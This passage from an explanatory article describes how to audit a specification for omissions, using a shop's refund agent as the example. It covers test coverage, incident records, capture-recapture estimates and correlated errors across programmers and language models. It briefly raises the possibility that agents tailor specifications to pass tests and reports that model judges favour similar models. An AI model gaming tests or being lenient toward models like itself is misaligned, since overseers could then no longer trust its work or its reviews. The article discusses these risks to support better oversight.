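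The gap in the specification for Prim's algorithm was more serious. The algorithm finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The test used three points, with links of weights 1, 2 and 3, so the correct answer was the links of weights 1 and 2. The agents couldn't prove this, because the specification mostly fixed the format of the output and never required the links to connect the points or to have the lowest total weight. Agents repaired the specification after several rounds of work.

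These were ordinary examples that any user of the algorithms might try. An auditor can test a prose draft in a similar way by picking something the shop takes for granted and asking a reader to derive it from the rules alone. For example, a reader can't derive from the refund draft that a customer never receives two payments for one claim.

Swamy and Lahiri warn that the other 44 specifications may have gaps that their small tests missed. Agents could also tailor a specification to the tests, although Swamy and Lahiri haven't seen this happen. They suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding those tests from the agents that write the specifications.

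### Why code coverage can't detect missing code

Many teams judge a test suite by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Suppose the refund agent has no code for checking an earlier payment. The tests can still reach 100% coverage, because coverage counts only lines that exist. Mechanical mutation has the same limitation, since it changes only existing lines.

In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) measured what these figures miss by comparing tests with documentation. Their tool uses a language model to list the behaviors that a reader of the documentation and code would expect from each function, then looks for a test of each one. In one Java library, the documentation for a function says that it returns the same empty array every time. The only test runs all the function's code but checks only that the array is empty, so it would still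 pass if the function began returning a new array each time.

In ten widely used Java libraries, the tool listed 20,729 expected behaviors. Paul and Holmes estimate that at least 17.5% had no test, after allowing for false alarms. The untested behaviors commonly involved error handling, empty inputs and side effects, all of which developers can test. Automatically generated tests did no better on four of the libraries: a language-model tool called ASTER left 27.1% of behaviors untested, and EvoSuite, which searches for tests that run more of the code, left 20.6%.

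The tool still reported at least one untested behavior in 38.2% of functions with perfect line coverage and in 29.6% of those with a perfect mutation score. These shares are probably too high, because only about 71% of the reported gaps were real and Paul and Holmes don't appear to have corrected for false alarms. Line coverage had almost no relation to how many expected behaviors the tests checked, and mutation score was a better guide.

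This study is about documented behaviors that nobody tested. An auditor can find omissions in a draft the same way, by comparing it with documents that the drafter didn't see. For example, the manual for the refund agent's payment tool might include a warning that a payment can succeed even when the reply is lost. If no rule in the draft covers that case, the auditor can ask the shop how the agent should handle it.

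### Learning from incidents

Records of past failures can include faults that nobody on a team would have imagined. Kahani and Bagherzadeh drew their classes of fault from the code of agent frameworks and from issue reports. Someone auditing a specification can use incident reports, support logs and accident databases in the same way.

Dang and colleagues note that flaws in the specifications of the internet's basic protocols sometimes came to light through attacks, and that implementers then had to change their software. In one example, attackers exploited the way computers handle overlapping pieces of a message. Similarly, the burst of debris in Lutz and Mikulski's spacecraft reports is a specific condition for engineers on later missions to cover.

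For each incident, an auditor can write down what the system should have done and check whether the draft requires it. A tester can then build a mutant, a deliberately faulty version of the system, that repeats the failure and check that the test suite catches it.

Any rule added to the draft should cover more than the original incident. Suppose the refund agent refunded a $40 item twice after a timeout. A rule about timeouts would prevent an exact repeat, but a rule that the shop pays each claim only once would also cover a customer who submits the same form twice.

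Different records also contain different failures. Customers who receive two refunds have little reason to complain, so the shop is more likely to find double payments in its bank statements than in its support log. Split claims may not be visible in either record until someone groups the payments by order. A stolen refund might appear in the support log weeks later, when the real account holder asks where the money went. An auditor who reads only complaints will mostly find cases where the shop paid too little or too late.

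A new agent has no history of its own, so the shop can start with records from the staff who used to handle refunds. But an agent may fail in ways that people did not. For example, it could resend a payment within seconds, whereas a person might hesitate. Incident records also can't contain failures that haven't happened yet, so the auditor still needs a hazard analysis for harms too serious to learn about from experience.

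## Estimating what an audit has missed

An audit that finds nine omissions may have found nine of ten or nine of thirty. To decide whether to keep looking, a team needs an estimate of the total. The team can delete some rules from the draft and see how many the audit reports, or have two auditors work separately and compare their findings. Both estimates tend to be too low, because an omission that every auditor overlooks has no effect on the numbers.

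### Deleting rules on purpose

In seeded deletion, someone removes known rules from a copy of the draft and gives the copy to the auditor. The share of deleted rules that the auditor reports is then a guide to how many of the real omissions the audit finds:

estimated omissions = (real omissions found) / (share of deleted rules found)

The refund draft is too short for this, so suppose the shop has a draft of 150 rules covering all its customer service. A colleague deletes 20 rules. The audit finds 18 of them, along with nine rules that were already missing before the deletion. The detection rate is 18/20, or 90%, so the estimated number of original omissions is 9/0.9, or ten, one of which the audit missed.

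Because twenty deletions are a small sample, the 95% interval for the detection rate is wide, from about 68% to 99%, which puts the total number of omissions between about 9 and 13. Even if the audit had reported all 20 deleted rules, the interval would extend down to 83%. The true uncertainty is somewhat wider, since chance also affects how many real omissions an audit finds. With a detection rate of exactly 90%, an audit of a draft with 12 omissions would find nine or fewer about 11% of the time.

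Software testers have used this idea since 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial faults in a program before testing it. In 1984, Musa and others objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Deleted rules probably have the same weakness.

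A deleted rule can be easier to find than one nobody wrote, because the rest of the draft often contains traces of it. If the colleague deletes rule 2 of the refund draft, rule 1 still has its $100 limit, so a reviewer only has to ask what happens to refunds above that amount. Nobody wrote a rule about account takeover, so the other rules contain no trace of one.

The other is that the drafter thought of every deleted rule. A model wrote the rule against disclosing customers' data because it is an obvious rule for such an agent, and a model auditor will probably think of it too. The real omissions are the requirements that did not occur to the drafter. Suppose the audit finds 90% of the deleted rules but only 50% of the real omissions. If it finds nine real omissions, the 90% rate gives an estimate of ten in total, when there are actually 18.

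Requirements that people once overlooked are better choices for deletion. The shop may have added some rules to an old policy only after losing money, and the colleague can delete any of those that appear in the new draft. Similarly, Briand and colleagues used two NASA specifications planted with defects that engineers had discovered only later in development.

The colleague should also renumber the remaining rules, remove examples that mention the deleted ones, and keep the number of deletions secret. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) compares models given the number of errors in a text with models not given it. Having the number raised GPT-5.4's score for reporting the right number of errors from 0.58 to 0.99, but its score for finding the actual errors stayed at 0.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for finding the actual errors rose from 0.28 to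 0.51. Such an improvement would also spoil the estimate, because the audit would do better on the deleted rules than it does in normal use, when nobody knows how many rules are missing.

Planted errors also show how low detection rates can be. *ProReviewer* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 115 scientific papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The best system reported 27% of the errors. At that rate, if an audit found nine real omissions, the specification would have had about 33. Some of the errors missing from the system's final review were in its working log, so a team should read an auditor's notes as well as its report.

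### Comparing two auditors

Biologists estimate the number of animals in an area by catching and marking some, releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of the population. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two auditors who examine the same draft separately. An omission that both find counts as recaptured.

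Suppose auditor A finds 12 omissions and auditor B finds 10, and 8 are the same. B found 8 of A's 12, or two thirds. If B also found two thirds of all the omissions, there are 10 ÷ (2/3), or 15. The general formula is

*N* = (*n*₁ × *n*₂) / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers the two auditors found and *m* is the number they both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different omissions, so one remains.

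El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table like this one:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 8 | 4 |
| A missed it | 2 | ? |

If the auditors are independent, B's chance of finding an omission is the same whether or not A found it. The ratio in the bottom row must then match the 8 to 4 in the top row, so the missing number is 1.

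The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If only six omissions were on both lists, the estimate would be 20, with 16 found and four remaining. Someone therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded entries describe the same omission. Matching too loosely makes the estimate too low. False alarms can also distort it by making it too high. If A's list also had four entries that the shop doesn't need, the formula would give 16 × 10 / 8, or 20. The shop should confirm the entries before anyone counts them.

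The formula rests on three assumptions:

- The draft does not change between the two audits.
- The auditors work independently.
- For a given auditor, every omission is equally easy to find.

Keeping the draft unchanged is easy. Auditors can avoid talking to each other, although that alone doesn't make them independent. The assumption that all omissions are equally hard to find is almost never true. Suppose a draft has 24 omissions, 12 obvious and 12 obscure, and each auditor has a 90% chance of finding an obvious one and a 10% chance of finding an obscure one. On average each auditor finds 12, and they have about 9.8 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives 12 × 12 / 9.8, or about 15, which is nine too low even though neither auditor influenced the other.

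With more auditors, a team can use an estimator that allows for differences in difficulty. The simplest version of one, the jackknife, is

*N* = *D* + *f*₁ × (*k* − 1) / *k*

where *k* is the number of auditors, *D* is the number of different omissions they found, and *f*₁ is the number that only one of them found. If four auditors find 14 omissions and only one auditor found each of 4 of these, the estimate is 14 + 4 × 3/4, or 17. The reasoning is that if many omissions were found by a single auditor, others probably escaped all four.

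A model can do this arithmetic, but someone should check that it has. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent told to estimate the number of unique documents in a collection by capture-recapture. The agent named the method but instead scaled up from a small sample, ignoring the data on duplicates it had already downloaded. A corrected estimate was closer to the truth but still too high.

### How far the estimates have erred

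Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs first applied capture-recapture to inspections of software designs in the early 1990s. They did not know how many defects the documents contained, so they checked the estimates by asking the inspectors, who found them plausible. This is weak support, because the inspectors had no independent way to know how many defects they had all missed.

Briand and colleagues used data from the NASA experiments on perspective-based reading, in which the documents' defects were known. They included only the sessions in which professionals read the requirements in their usual way. Six to eight people had inspected each of the eight document versions, which contained 15 to 29 defects each. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of a given size, calculated an estimate for each team and compared it with the true number of defects.

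| What the estimator allows for | Median error, two inspectors | Median error, three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| No differences | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ in skill (the formula above) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ in difficulty (jackknife) | −52% | −28% |

If the estimate of 15 in the earlier example were 45% too low, the true number would be about 27, leaving 13 omissions to find rather than one.

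Briand and colleagues conclude that no estimator is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the jackknife had a low median error, but individual estimates still varied a good deal. The defects included ambiguities and wrong facts as well as omissions. Omissions are often harder to notice, so an estimate for omissions alone could be less accurate.

Briand and colleagues tried scaling up each document's estimate, using the typical error on the other documents to set the correction. This removed most of the error averaged over all the documents. It did not work for individual documents, because estimates that had been far too low stayed too low and estimates that had been about right became too high.

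Even a poor estimate can improve the decision about whether to inspect again. In simulated two-person code inspections, El-Emam and Laitenberger found that a version of the formula corrected for small samples was a better guide to this decision than the usual practice of never reinspecting. People may also estimate well without a formula. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, note that most evaluations recommend the jackknife but that reports of its use in practice are lacking.

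### Ten omissions that neither auditor can find

In the example with auditors A and B, suppose the draft has ten more omissions that neither could find, perhaps because both know a lot about refunds and nothing about fraud. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate stays at 15 while the true number is 25, and no calculation on the lists can reveal the error. The shop believes the audit has found 14 of 15 omissions, or 93%, when it has found 14 of 25, or 56%.

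Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Engineers had proposed having different teams write versions of the same critical program, running them all, and using the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together.

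Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and the researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

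Six of the programs never failed, and the least reliable one failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 that Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies for independent failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. One of these shared faults was an omission. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. In another, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

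Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analyzed involved students from both universities, and the most experienced student's program shared several faults with others. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In an audit, two people who have never met can therefore overlook the same requirement.

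The experiment used short programs, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to others. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton partially replicated the experiment with a different problem and also found that failures were not independent. Hatton later showed that using several versions can still make a system more reliable. Similarly, a second auditor can be worth having for the omissions they find, even if comparing the two auditors' lists gives a poor estimate of how many omissions both missed.

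### Whether models make the same mistakes

If one model drafts the rules and another audits them, the audit depends on the second model finding requirements that the first missed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

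| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Agreement was higher when both models were more accurate. Using models from different companies helped only a little. After allowing for accuracy and other shared features, when two models were both wrong, those from the same company gave the same wrong answer only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than those from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

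These figures don't show how often two models fail on the same question, which is closer to what matters for omissions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come nearer with a measure that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

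How often two models agree by chance depends on their accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so a raw agreement of 81% would not show that they are similar. A similarity of 0 means two models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, when available.

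Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of difficult questions, the more accurate models were more similar. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

They also tested nine judge models, which decided from their own knowledge whether 39 other models' answers were correct. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for each model's actual accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model gave a small Qwen model 71% and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A model that audits a similar model's draft may accept it too readily for the same reason.

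Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now well over a year old. Neither study measured whether models overlook the same requirements, and some newer evidence suggests that models differ considerably in what they find. When Dang and colleagues had three models look for gaps in 5G standards, all three reported the same gap at most 17% of the time. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), three models reviewed scientific papers with the same software, and all three flagged 32% of the paragraphs that any of them had flagged. Human reviewers mostly flagged different paragraphs than the AI systems did.

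This is a good reason to use several models and to include people. It doesn't show how many problems all the models miss, because those problems aren't on any of the lists. Low overlap can also come from false alarms, which differ more or less at random from one model to the next.

### Shared mistakes in eleven Ethereum clients

Ethereum, a network for digital currency and contracts, runs on several programs called clients, which different teams write from the same specification. A common way to find errors is to give all the clients the same input and look for one that behaves differently, but this can't reveal a mistake that every team has made.

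*SPECA* (Kamba and Sannai, 2026) describes an auditing system designed for such cases. A model extracts the requirements from the specification, turns them into a checklist and finds the code that should satisfy each item. When one client fails an item, the system checks the same item in the others. Kamba and Sannai entered the system in a contest to audit 11 clients before a network upgrade. The organizers accepted 17 of its 54 reports, and 13 of those came from checking other clients for a fault already found in one. For example, one client lacked a check on time slots, and a second turned out to lack it too.

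The 13 reports show that separate teams make the same mistakes, but not how often, because the system was looking specifically for repeated faults. Sixteen of the 17 reports were in the lowest severity class, and the system found none of the contest's seven high- or medium-severity issues. Four of those seven involved details or unstated assumptions in the specification. A revised version later found two of the three high-severity issues in the six clients Kamba and Sannai tested it on, but this was an easier test because they had designed the revision after studying what the first version missed in the same contest.

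One wrong assumption can affect many of an audit's findings. The prompts treated messages from one part of the network as possibly hostile, although the contest rules treated that part as trusted. This kind of mismatch accounted for 21 of the 37 rejected reports. Running the same prompt again, or on another model, would probably have repeated the mistake.

Kamba and Sannai also assume that the specification is correct. If it lacked a requirement, the checklist would lack it too, and all 11 clients could omit it and still pass every check. Kamba and Sannai attribute the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment to an ambiguous specification. Knight and Leveson, however, concluded that none of the shared faults they had studied came from the specification, which they had corrected with the help of an earlier experiment. Clearer wording in a draft is therefore useful, but it won't by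 itself make readers' errors independent.

### What independence takes

Having a different model audit the draft is a sensible start and costs little. But if both models work from the same request, they lack the same facts, and if both get the same instructions, they will tend to search in the same places. The due-diligence study found that new ways of searching added far more than repeating an old one. A team will probably gain most by varying the evidence, the method and the people as well as the model. For the refund agent, it might assign three auditors like this:

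| Auditor | Evidence | Method | Omissions within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that did not write the draft | The draft's own terms | Condition table | Late returns |
| A payments engineer | The payment tool's manual and the shop's bank statements | STPA on "issue refund" | Double payments |
| A fraud specialist | Disputed refunds, grouped by order and account | Working backward from past losses | Split claims, account takeover |

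The assignments are easier to choose in hindsight, but each auditor has information that the others lack. The team can lose this advantage if a single model prepares everything. If the drafting model also summarizes the dispute records for the fraud specialist, the specialist will see only the cases the model selected. If it merges the three lists, it may discard an unfamiliar entry as a duplicate or a false alarm. People should have access to the original records and to each auditor's full list.

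Auditors with different specialties find more omissions, but they also make the capture-recapture formula overestimate the total. If the payments engineer finds 12 omissions, the fraud specialist finds 10, and only two are the same, the formula estimates a total of 60. The overlap is small because they looked for different things, so it isn't evidence that dozens of omissions remain. For the estimate, the team needs auditors who each try to cover the whole draft, preferably at least four.

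A specialist can then test the estimate. Suppose the general auditors have found 14 omissions and the estimated total is 15. If a fraud specialist then finds four that nobody else found, there are at least 18, so the estimate was too low and the general auditors probably share a blind spot. If the specialist finds nothing new, that is some evidence for the estimate, at least for fraud. A high estimate from general auditors is a reason to keep looking, but if an omission could do serious harm, a low estimate is a poor reason to stop.

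The team can also record the omissions found after release and compare the count with the estimate. If the team estimated one omission and the shop finds five in the first month, the next audit needs different auditors or different evidence, not just a larger number added to the result.
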